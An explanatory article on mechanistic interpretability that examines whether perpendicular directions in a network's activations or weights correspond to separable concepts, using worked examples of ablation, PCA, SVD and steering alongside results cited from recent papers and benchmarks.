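# Whether orthogonal directions in a neural network are separable concepts

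## What orthogonality says about two directions and what separability would add

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and produces a new list, called the network's activation at that layer for that input. In a language model, an activation often has thousands of entries, most of which mean little to a person individually. To describe activations better, researchers often measure them all along the same set of directions, usually at right angles to one another.

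This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Perpendicular directions appeal to researchers because they look like separate parts. If one direction represented the language of a text and a perpendicular one represented its sentiment, a researcher could read, remove or change either without affecting the other. Networks sometimes work like this, but whether they do in a given case depends on more than the angle.

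### Activations, directions and projections

An activation with d entries is a vector x in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector r of length one in the same space. The inner product r·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It gives the projection of x onto r, which is the distance x extends along r. Two directions r and s are orthogonal when r·s = 0. With the ordinary Euclidean inner product, this means they are at a right angle, but a different inner product would make different pairs orthogonal.

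A direction may stand for a concept or a feature. A concept is a property that people can name and could vary while holding others fixed, such as grammatical gender. A feature is a unit of representation that the network itself uses, whether or not anyone has a name for it. The linear representation hypothesis connects both to geometry. In Barez and colleagues' version, a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection of an activation onto that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation shifts the network's behaviour to match. They find good support for the claim that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence that not all do.

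*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input, to explain why it considers directions rather than just the entries of the list. Suppose we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and multiply the weights that come next by the inverse of M. The network computes exactly what it did before, although the entries of the embeddings have changed, so an embedding's individual entries have no special standing. Unless M only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, it also changes the angle between some perpendicular directions so that they are no longer perpendicular. An angle between two directions is therefore not, by itself, a fact about what the network computes.

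### Where perpendicular directions come from

Principal component analysis is the oldest of the usual methods. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces it with a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras. Each camera records two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers, although the ball moves along only one line. The analysis recovers that line by finding the direction along which the data vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to those already found, and repeats this until the dimensions run out. These directions are the principal components.

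Shlens assumes that the directions in this procedure are perpendicular because that gives the problem an efficient exact solution. A researcher who runs the analysis on a network's activations will get perpendicular axes whatever the network is doing, so the right angles are not evidence about the network.

Singular value decomposition also gives these axes. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) explains that any matrix X factors as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are mutually perpendicular, the columns of V are too, and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries. If the columns of X are data points with their mean subtracted, the columns of U are the principal components. Researchers also apply the decomposition to a network's weight matrices. A weight matrix maps each column of V, an input direction, to the matching column of U, an output direction, scaled by the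 corresponding entry in Σ. Axes from either kind of decomposition are spectral axes. Researchers can also obtain perpendicular directions through training, by optimising a rotation of the activation space.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may store more features than that, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes, much as principal component analysis would, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This caused interference, meaning that when one feature was present, others appeared to be slightly present too. In a network that stores features this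 way, many of them can be at best almost orthogonal.

### What removing a direction guarantees

To find out what a direction does, researchers remove it. Directional ablation replaces the activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The inner product r·x measures how far x extends along r, multiplying by r turns that number back into a vector, and subtracting it leaves an activation whose projection onto r is zero. Now take a second direction s and compute its projection after the removal:

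s·x′ = s·x − (s·r)(r·x)

If r and s are orthogonal, s·r is zero, so the last term vanishes and s·x′ equals s·x. Orthogonality guarantees only that removing r leaves the reading on s unchanged. If r and s overlap, removing r changes the reading. For example, if s·r is 0.2 and x extends 5 units along r, the ablation lowers the reading on s by 1. Similarly, adding a multiple of r changes the reading on s by that multiple times s·r.

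The guarantee holds only at the point in the network where the researcher intervenes. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a later layer can put back what the ablation removed. For this reason, *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which studies how language models represent whether statements are true, applies the formula at every layer and every position in the text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) likewise projects one direction out of all 80 layers of its model. Repeating the ablation keeps the projection onto r at zero throughout, but the projection onto s can still change in later layers because it depends on what earlier layers computed from the altered activation.

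### The assumption that right angles mean independent control

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to strengthen or weaken a trait. Much of the literature on steering goes beyond the guarantee and treats orthogonal directions as features that can be changed separately. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) states the common assumption that two features can be "changed independently" only if the inner product of their directions is zero. Braun's list of properties that a linear direction might have includes "disentanglement", which means that orthogonal directions let one feature change without affecting the others. Braun presents this as an idealisation and considers it almost certainly false that all features in language models are linear and disentangled.

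The assumption has respectable theoretical support. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that when feature directions are almost orthogonal, intervening on a single feature causes only limited distortion in a model's output. The bound is proven only for an idealised model in which the activation is a sparse linear combination of features, whereas real networks apply nonlinear steps between an activation and the output.

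An experiment on two personality traits suggests that giving each trait its own axis does not fully separate them. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, reason that unrelated concepts probably have nearly orthogonal steering vectors, so steering along one should have little effect on the other. Warmth and sycophancy are related, and their vectors interfere. Without steering, the model scored 61.5% on warmth and 85% on sycophancy. Steering to reduce sycophancy also lowered warmth to 26.5%, and steering to increase warmth at the same time raised it only to 30%. When the researchers changed coordinates to give each trait its own axis and steered both again, warmth reached 42% or 43%, depending on the variant of the method, which was still below its score without steering.

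That is a real improvement, but warmth still ends up almost 20 points below its unsteered level in a run meant to increase it. The behaviours were still linked even though the coordinates were independent by construction. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining drop partly to an intrinsic link between the traits, which seems plausible.

### Four claims about a pair of directions

The assumption runs together four claims. They differ in what a researcher would have to know in order to check them.

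| Claim about r and s | Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inner product | r·s = 0 | The two vectors |
| Zero correlation | The projections r·x and s·x have covariance zero | The vectors and the data |
| Statistical independence | Knowing r·x gives no information about s·x | The vectors and the full distribution of the data |
| Separability | Changing one leaves the content and the downstream effect of the other unchanged, within a stated tolerance | An intervention on the network |

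Whether the projections onto two directions are uncorrelated depends on the data as well as the angle between the directions. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the projections onto directions r and s have covariance r·(Cs). Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 4. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their projections have a correlation of −0.6. The directions (1, 1) and (4, −1) meet at about 59 degrees, and their projections are uncorrelated. Principal components are a special case in which the directions are perpendicular and the projections are uncorrelated. They are eigenvectors of C, so Cs is a multiple of s, and r·(Cs) is zero whenever r·s is. However, the axes are not unique if two components have equal variance.

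Zero correlation is in turn a weaker condition than independence. Shlens notes that principal component analysis removes only second-order dependence (correlation), so other kinds of dependence can remain.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that orthogonality and statistical independence do not imply each other in three or more dimensions. They consider an image classifier that scores an activation by its inner product with a vector w, and a concept represented by a vector c. The classifier's score can depend on the concept even when w and c are perpendicular. Their example is an activation drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius one. Its projections onto two perpendicular axes are dependent because the squares of all the coordinates must add up to 1. In three dimensions, if the first coordinate is 0.9, neither of the others can exceed 0.44 in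 size. By symmetry the coordinates are also uncorrelated, so the example shows that neither orthogonality nor zero correlation guarantees independence. The example is plausible because many networks rescale their activations to roughly the same length between layers.

For the converse, Teneggi and Sulam choose a w that is not perpendicular to c and construct a random activation. They toss a coin to decide whether the activation's component along c is positive or negative, then choose the rest so that the whole activation's inner product with w is the same either way. The classifier's score is therefore independent of the concept, even though w and c are not perpendicular. The pair at 59 degrees above is a simpler example if the data are normally distributed, because zero correlation then implies independence.

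### A worked example in which only separability fails

Separability concerns what the network does next, and neither the angle nor the data can settle that. The smallest example needs two features and one neuron. Let feature a lie along the first axis and feature b along the second, each either 0 or 1, so that the activation is the pair (a, b). The next layer computes

output = ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The table lists all four inputs. Its last column belongs to a second network, identical except that it does not subtract 1.

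| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | The same after ablating a | ReLU(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Raising b from 0 to 1 changes the output of the first network only if a is 1. Ablating a changes the activation to (0, b). The projection onto b's axis stays the same, as orthogonality guarantees, so b can still be read from this layer without error. But the output is now ReLU(b − 1), which is zero for either value of b, so b no longer affects the output.

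Suppose also that two fair coin flips determine a and b. Then the directions are orthogonal, and the projections are uncorrelated and statistically independent. Every condition in the earlier table holds except separability.

The second network has the same directions, data and weights on a and b. In this network, raising b adds 1 to the output whether a is 0 or 1, and it still adds 1 after the ablation. So whether a and b are separable depends on a single constant in the next layer, and its value can't be determined from the activations at this layer.

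The size of the damage also depends on the ablation method. Some researchers replace a projection with its average over the data instead of zero. With a fixed at its average of 1/2, raising b moves the first network's output from 0 to 1/2. With a fixed at 1, b has its full effect. The effect of b without a has no single value in this network, because the network uses b only in combination with a.

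Neurons like this one need not be rare. ReLU(a + b − 1) is the logical AND of a and b, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use it as the building block of a theory of how networks compute. They prove that if only a few features are present at a time, a layer far smaller than one with a neuron for every pair can make every pairwise AND readable. Each neuron in it responds when at least two members of a random subset of features are present. They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes these ANDs readable before any training. Both results concern the limit of very many features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one factor in the required width is the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorems therefore do not describe networks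 of practical size, but they suggest that interactions between perpendicular features can arise without special design.

The example used a favorable case, in which a and b were exactly 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features whose projections stay close to 0 or 1 from features whose present and absent cases merely fall on opposite sides of a dividing plane. Two features of the second kind can have perpendicular read-off directions, yet the next layer may be unable to make their AND readable by a linear rule, because some cases lie arbitrarily close to the plane. Perpendicular read-offs ensure neither that a network can use two features together nor that it uses them separately.

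### Double dissociation as the test

Being able to read a property from an activation is weak evidence that the network has a separate part for it. In three language models, *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found that a linear classifier could identify a text's subject area with more than 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons was specialised enough to give a single subject more than a 0.60 share. About 1% of neurons passed that threshold for the language of the text. This counts against separate neurons for subject areas but does not rule out separate subspaces. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still keep them separate.

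To test for separate subspaces, Saha and colleagues borrow a standard from the study of brain damage called double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Damage to one region harms one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. They call this the gold standard for modularity because, they argue, it shows that two functions rely on separable machinery and don't merely activate different populations of neurons. In their version for networks, they transform the activation so that one block of coordinates should serve function A and another block function B. They set the first block to zero, transform back, let the network run, and measure both functions. Then they restore the first block and do the same with the second. The directions pass if each ablation harms its own function and spares the other.

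One successful ablation falls well short of this. It may show only that the network is fragile, so careful studies also remove a random direction for comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the answers still tended to derail, which was the behaviour under study. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the derailments, leaving 9 in one run and 5 in the other. The comparison is good evidence that the fitted direction matters to that behaviour, but it does not show whether the direction can change without disturbing some other behaviour.

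When an ablation harms one function and leaves a second intact, there are two possible explanations besides separability. The harmed function may be the harder of the two, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Or the harmed function may depend on what the intact one uses, but not the reverse. If the small network above had two outputs, one that computes a AND b and one that reports b, ablating a would leave the AND output stuck at zero and the report of b perfect, which looks like clean separation. The shared dependence on b would show up only when b is ablated, which would leave both outputs stuck at zero.

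A function can also look intact after a component is removed because other components compensate for the loss. Barez and colleagues list this, the hydra effect, among the limits of such interventions. They add that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the network's only representation of it, or a complete one.

Passing a double dissociation test supports separability only for the functions the researcher measured, and only within the tolerance set for calling a function spared. Suppose a network has one output for a, one for b, and a third for a AND b. Ablating a destroys the first output and spares the second, and ablating b does the opposite, so these two outputs dissociate perfectly. But ablating a also stops b from affecting the third output.

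## Principal components and the statistical modes of the training data

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so the first thing to test is whether the directions of greatest variance are concepts. That depends on where the variance comes from. In a language model, some of it reflects statistics of the training text, and recent theory describes fairly precisely which statistics.

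### A matrix of which words can follow which contexts

Language models learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, called the context, the model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which can be parts of words.) Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study how this training arranges word and context vectors. They begin with a matrix with one row for each word and one column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context at least once in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's mean. If two words in a four-word vocabulary follow a context, their entries become 0.5 and the other two become −0.5.

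The singular value decomposition of this centred matrix gives a list of modes, each with a weight for every word, a weight for every context, and a singular value that measures its strength. In an invented example, the vocabulary is shark, dog, water lily and oak. Nine contexts allow either only the animals or only the plants, and four others allow either only the water-dwellers or only the land-dwellers. The first mode then gives shark and dog a weight of 0.5 and the two plants −0.5, with a singular value of 3, the square root of nine. The second mode separates the water-dwellers from the land-dwellers in the same way, with a singular value of 2. Here each mode is a concept, and its strength depends on how many contexts separate the words along that distinction.

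The model never constructs the centred matrix. Its link to the model comes from an idealised model in which training can place every word vector and context vector freely, and a word's score after a context is the inner product of their vectors. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and the penalty on their size is vanishingly small, they settle into directions given by the singular vectors of another matrix. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the centred matrix in place of that one, which a proof justifies in symmetric cases and experiments support in others. Each mode of the data then has its own direction among the word vectors, perpendicular to the others. The projection of a word's vector onto that direction is the word's weight in the mode times the square root of the mode's singular value.

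### Why the network learns strong modes first

For the order of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the usual training loss with squared error, so that training fits the product of the word and context vectors directly to the centred matrix. They also start the vectors very small and already aligned with the singular vectors. Under these conditions the modes do not interact. If σ is a mode's singular value and s is how much of the mode the network has learned, s grows at a rate proportional to

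s(σ − s)

While s is tiny, it grows almost exponentially at a rate proportional to σ. Growth stops when s reaches σ. Since every mode starts from the same tiny value, the time each one takes to appear is roughly proportional to 1/σ. In the limit as the starting value approaches zero, each mode appears in a sudden step. In the invented example, the network would learn animal versus plant in two thirds of the time it needs for water versus land.

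The alignment at the start is a strong assumption, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that small random starting values give qualitatively the same behaviour. They also observe the same order in networks trained with the usual loss, for which they have no formula. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" had learned the broad classes of animals and plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). It learned finer ones, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. They also trained a small image classifier on two common digit classes with 100 examples each and two rare ones with 10 each. The theory gives singular values in the ratio 3.2 : 2.3 : 1 for distinguishing the two common classes, common from rare classes, and the two rare classes. The classifier learned these distinctions in that order.

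In this theory, orthogonality lets each mode grow during training as if the others were absent. This independence does not imply that a person can name each mode, or that the trained network uses the modes separately.

### Reading sign patterns across several axes

With more natural text, the modes stop looking like concepts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts of two to six words from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and did the same with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They computed the decomposition directly and inspected the words with the largest weights in individual modes. These lists had no clear theme. (The paper calls every mode a "concept", whether or not a person could name it.)

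Meaning appeared when they combined modes. They gave each word a plus or minus sign for each of the strongest modes and grouped words with the same string of signs, so five modes allow up to 32 groups. Within a group, they ranked words by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. In TinyStories, the groups included past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In WikiText, they included months, numbers and units. Adding modes splits the groups further. In TinyStories, a plus on both of the first two modes picks out verbs, the third mode separates past from present, and the fifth separates forms ending in -ing from other present-tense verbs.

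The argument for reading signs this way is based on the order of learning. The strongest modes are the broadest distinctions in the data, and a specific category is a combination of several of them. No single axis represents "past-tense verb" because the category requires particular signs on at least three axes.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Building the full matrix for GPT-2's training data would be impractical, so they decomposed the model's own output word vectors and again found coherent groups. The theory does not cover GPT-2, because its vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that such a network keeps only the strongest modes, and the result of a small synthetic test with three dimensions was consistent with this.

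These groupings are evidence that the leading modes carry grammatical information, but weaker evidence that the individual axes are meaningful. Only some sign strings give coherent groups, and the researchers chose how many modes to combine by looking for the most interpretable results. They also ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the words' weights in the same five or six leading modes, and it also recovered past-tense verbs, proper names, numbers and conjunctions. K-means uses only the distances between points, which don't change when the axes are rotated, so it would find the same clusters with any other perpendicular axes for the same space.

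### When the spectral axes are the factors

In some data the spectral axes must coincide with nameable properties. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out such a case exactly. Their items have a shape, s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and a colour, c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any vector that depends only on these two properties can be written as

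m + s·p + c·q + sc·w

where m is the overall mean, p is the effect of shape, q is the effect of colour, and w is an interaction, which has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the other for blue squares and red circles.

The result requires all four combinations to be equally common and the vectors m, p, q and w to be mutually perpendicular. Swapping the labels "square" and "circle", or "red" and "blue", throughout the data must also leave the similarities between items unchanged. Yang and colleagues impose this structure on the inputs, the targets and the network's starting state. Shape, colour and their interaction are then separate modes throughout training, and each grows according to its own equation. The exact solution also requires a linear network whose output weights are always optimal for the current activations, as if they learned much faster than the earlier layer.

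Even then, shape may not be separable from colour. Turning a red circle into a red square moves the activation by 2(p + w), while turning a blue circle into a blue square moves it by 2(p − w). The two moves are parallel only if w is zero. If the squared length of w is a third of that of p, they are 60 degrees apart, and a single "shape direction" describes both poorly. Yang and colleagues call the cosine of this angle "abstraction" and treat the interaction as noise that lowers it.

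They also derive the cosine's value at the end of training. Let ν be the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode. The trained network's ν is the geometric mean of the ν of the inputs and the ν of the targets, and the cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). If ν is 1/4 in the inputs and 1/100 in the targets, the trained network's ν is 1/20 and the cosine is about 0.90, compared with 0.6 in the raw inputs. If the targets only label shape and colour, their ν is zero and the cosine reaches 1. The cosine can end lower in real networks. In a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes, it rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

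Symmetric data can align the spectral axes with shape and colour, and suitable targets can make shape have the same effect in both colours. Both results concern a small family of idealised datasets, and there is little reason to expect natural text to be so balanced.

### What happens when two modes tie

The shape and colour modes must also differ in strength, because spectral axes are not unique when two modes are equally strong. Suppose shape and colour are equally strong and an item's activation is the pair (s, c). Then the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 capture as much variance as the shape and colour axes, and so does every other rotation of that pair. Which pair a spectral method returns depends on details of the software or on chance in the sample.

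The choice matters as soon as someone ablates an axis.

| Item | Activation | After ablating shape | After ablating (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Ablating the shape axis removes shape from every item and leaves colour intact. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 moves red squares and blue circles to zero, which makes them identical, while blue squares and red circles keep both properties. Someone who guessed for the items at zero would still name the shape correctly for 75% of all items, and the same is true of colour. Ablating (1, −1)/√2 gives the same two scores but affects the other half of the items. A double dissociation test would therefore fail on these two diagonal axes, even though the network may represent shape and colour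 perfectly separately.

Labels would resolve the tie, because swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the data leaves the shape axis unchanged and reverses the colour axis, but turns (1, 1) into (1, −1). However, a researcher who has the labels does not need a spectral method to find the axes.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider data in which every context has exactly one possible next word and all words are equally common. All the singular values are then equal. If half the words are more common than the rest, the modes that distinguish common words from one another still tie with each other, and so do those that distinguish rare words from one another. They write these modes as cosine waves, which is one convenient choice. The data uniquely determine only the mode that separates common words from rare ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also show that reweighting the examples can make all the singular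 values equal. The network then learns every mode at the same moment, so the modes cannot be distinguished by the order of learning either.

Near-ties in variance are almost as much of a problem as exact ties, because a small imbalance in the sample can make the principal components mix two properties. If shape and colour have equal variance and are correlated, however weakly, the principal components are exactly the two diagonal axes. If shape has 10% more variance than colour and their correlation is 0.1, the leading component lies about 32 degrees from the shape axis.

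### How principal components score in benchmarks

The survey by Barez and colleagues gives two reasons why principal components may not match a network's features. Much of the information of interest depends on context, so overall variance doesn't capture it, and the features may overlap, which principal components cannot do. The survey also cites two benchmarks that test different uses of the components.

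Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept they had 144 short texts, half of which expressed it. In their principal-component method, they computed the leading component of the activations from the texts that expressed the concept, then projected the activations of new text onto it to detect the concept. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The leading component scored 0.652, while the difference between the average activations of the two groups of texts scored 0.942. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, scored 0.695 when they chose its direction using existing labels and 0.917 when they used the training texts to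 choose the best one.

For steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each output from 0 to 2 based on how strongly the concept appeared, how fluent the text was, and whether it followed the instruction. The leading component scored 0.105, the difference in averages scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The leading component's low score is weak evidence about principal components in particular, because the direction of a linear classifier scored slightly lower, at 0.098, despite detecting concepts almost perfectly. The ranking of sparse autoencoders is disputed, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

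Principal components probably do poorly on the detection test because other properties of a text vary more than whether it expresses one particular concept, even when half the texts do. Wu and colleagues computed the components only from texts that express the concept, and the variance among those texts should mostly reflect other things. But they found no significant difference when they used all the texts instead.

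Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a test that does not depend on the leading component alone. They start with a hypothesis about a variable the model computes, such as whether to carry a one in an addition. They run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A training procedure chooses which principal components to swap. A second method uses the same procedure to choose individual entries of the activation, and a third, distributed alignment search, trains a new set of perpendicular directions for each variable. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

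| Variable and model | Individual entries | Principal components | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma 2 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| The same, Llama 3.1 | 69 | 72 | 74 |
| Answer to a question about an object's colour, Gemma 2 | 84 | 57 | 95 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Carry in a two-digit addition, Llama 3.1 | 47 | 37 | 54 |

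Principal components did no better overall than the raw entries, which have no special standing as concepts. The components did worst on the questions about colours, where Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to estimate them well. Principal components beat sparse autoencoders in some comparisons, such as by 64 to 54 in the first row.

The trained directions generally did best, and they are also perpendicular within each variable's subspace. Perpendicularity within a subspace is therefore not an obstacle, and the problem seems to be choosing directions by variance. The comparison does not settle whether different variables have perpendicular subspaces, because the method trains each subspace separately. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that used nonlinear functions during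 training improved substantially on this task, so linear directions do not set the limit on performance.

No other fixed set of the same number of directions rebuilds the data with less squared error than the principal components. They lose this advantage when each input can use its own few directions from a larger dictionary. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared the two approaches on vectors that summarise satellite images. The dictionaries gave lower error with the same average number of active directions per image location.

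### A leading component that is mostly not about the text

In many language models, the leading component has little to do with the content of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that it held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. This is caused by massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few positions in the text. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, positions that receive attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of their content. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text cut the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

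A component like this distorts any measure based on variance. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading component. This distortion may also have contributed to the poor detection scores above, since the leading component holds 78% and 70% of the variance in the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models that Wu and colleagues used.

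Delisle and Tan used ablation to test whether the leading component matters to the model's output, since large variance alone does not show that it does. They took the 50 dictionary features whose removal did the most damage and split each feature's contribution to the activation into a part along the leading component and a part orthogonal to it. For one feature at a time, they removed the whole contribution, then only the first part, then only the second. They measured damage as the rise in prediction loss, in nats. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct next word falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The table shows the sum of the 50 separate effects in GPT-2, followed by the effect of removing together a larger group of features, those most aligned with the leading component.

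| Removed in GPT-2 | Whole contribution | Part along the leading component | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features, one at a time (summed) | 4.834 | 0.055 | 4.713 |
| 455 aligned features, all together | 2.385 | 0.825 | 1.318 |

The part along the leading component accounted for much more of the damage when Delisle and Tan removed the aligned features together than in the first row, where it seems almost irrelevant. The difference was starker in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing 141 features together raised the loss by 7.719 nats. Removing only the part along the leading component raised it by 6.114 nats, and removing only the orthogonal part raised it by 0.662. The effects of the two parts need not add up to the total, because the loss is not a linear function of the activation.

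Delisle and Tan explain the pattern by cancellation. Suppose two features each make an angle of 80 degrees with the leading component, on opposite sides of it. To rebuild an activation that extends one unit along the component, each feature contributes half a unit along it and about 2.8 units orthogonal to it, and the orthogonal parts cancel. Removing one feature leaves an error of half a unit along the component and 2.8 units orthogonal to it, so 97% of the squared error is orthogonal. Removing both leaves an error of one unit along the component and none orthogonal to it. The large orthogonal effect of removing one feature can therefore come from breaking the cancellation rather than from losing important content that the feature held there.

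The leading component can nonetheless be handled separately. Delisle and Tan subtract it from every activation, train the dictionary on what remains, and add it back before returning the activation to the model, whose attention sinks depend on it. Without this step, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in the worst-affected models had no match in a second training run. With it, the share of the top 50 that had a match ranged from 73% to 99.5% across the affected models.

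## Singular directions inside attention heads

A principal component is a direction in which activations vary, but that variation may have little effect on the rest of the network. The weights are more direct evidence of what a network uses, because a weight matrix determines which directions of an activation can affect the next step, and how strongly. The best case for treating spectral axes as parts comes from the weights of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text.

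### What an attention head computes

At each position in the text, an attention head compares the activation there, the query r, with the activation at each position up to that point, the keys. For a key s, the comparison gives the score

score(r, s) = r·(Ωs)

where Ω is the head's query-key matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head is said to attend to the keys with large weights. The head then averages the keys' activations using these weights, multiplies the average by a second matrix, the output-value matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The first matrix determines where information comes from, and the second determines what information moves.

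In GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, activations have 768 entries, but each head works in only 64 dimensions. Singular value decomposition therefore writes the query-key matrix as a sum of 64 terms:

score(r, s) = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄·r)(v₆₄·s)

Each term multiplies the query's projection onto one direction by the key's projection onto another, then scales the product by a singular value. The output-value matrix is also a sum of one-dimensional maps, each from an input direction to an output direction. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) compares this to a store of keys and values, in which each input direction retrieves its own output. Leaving aside constant terms, an activation perpendicular to all 64 input directions produces no output, and a query perpendicular to all 64 u directions gives every key the same score, so the head attends to all of them equally.

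With the attention weights held fixed, changing the activation along one of a head's singular input directions changes the head's output along only one direction, and these output directions are perpendicular to each other. Any other set of perpendicular input axes gives outputs that are not all perpendicular, unless some singular values are equal. In this limited sense, each singular direction is a separate channel through the head.

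Each singular direction adds a separate term to a head's attention scores, but its effect on the attention weights depends on the other directions, because the terms are added before the softmax. Suppose a head compares two keys with otherwise equal scores, and two singular directions each raise the first key's score by 2. The first key gets a weight of 0.98, and removing one direction lowers it to 0.88. If the other direction had contributed nothing, the same removal would have lowered the weight from 0.88 to 0.50.

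Researchers also decompose the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits their weights in GPT-2 models into perpendicular "detector-effector units", each pairing an input pattern with an output. It reports finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. But a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so perpendicular inputs can interact, as they did in the neuron that computed a AND b.

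### Labels for singular directions

Interest in these directions grew out of an observation by Millidge and Black in 2022. Molina recounts that they compared the output directions of attention heads with the model's word vectors and found that the words closest to a direction often shared a theme. In some heads, most of the directions concerned a single topic. The singular vectors were also easier to interpret than the rows and columns of the matrices they came from.

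*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applied the idea to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. It described each output direction as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. One direction received the labels "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another received several phrases about winter. The labels for each direction fit together partly because the method favours concepts similar to those it has already chosen.

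An ablation by Gentile and colleagues gives better evidence. They used Waterbirds, a test in which many photographs show birds against backgrounds that do not match their habitats. They had a language model pick out the singular directions whose labels concerned backgrounds, then removed those directions.

| Removed from CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
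| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular directions, same number | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular directions labelled as backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.6 |

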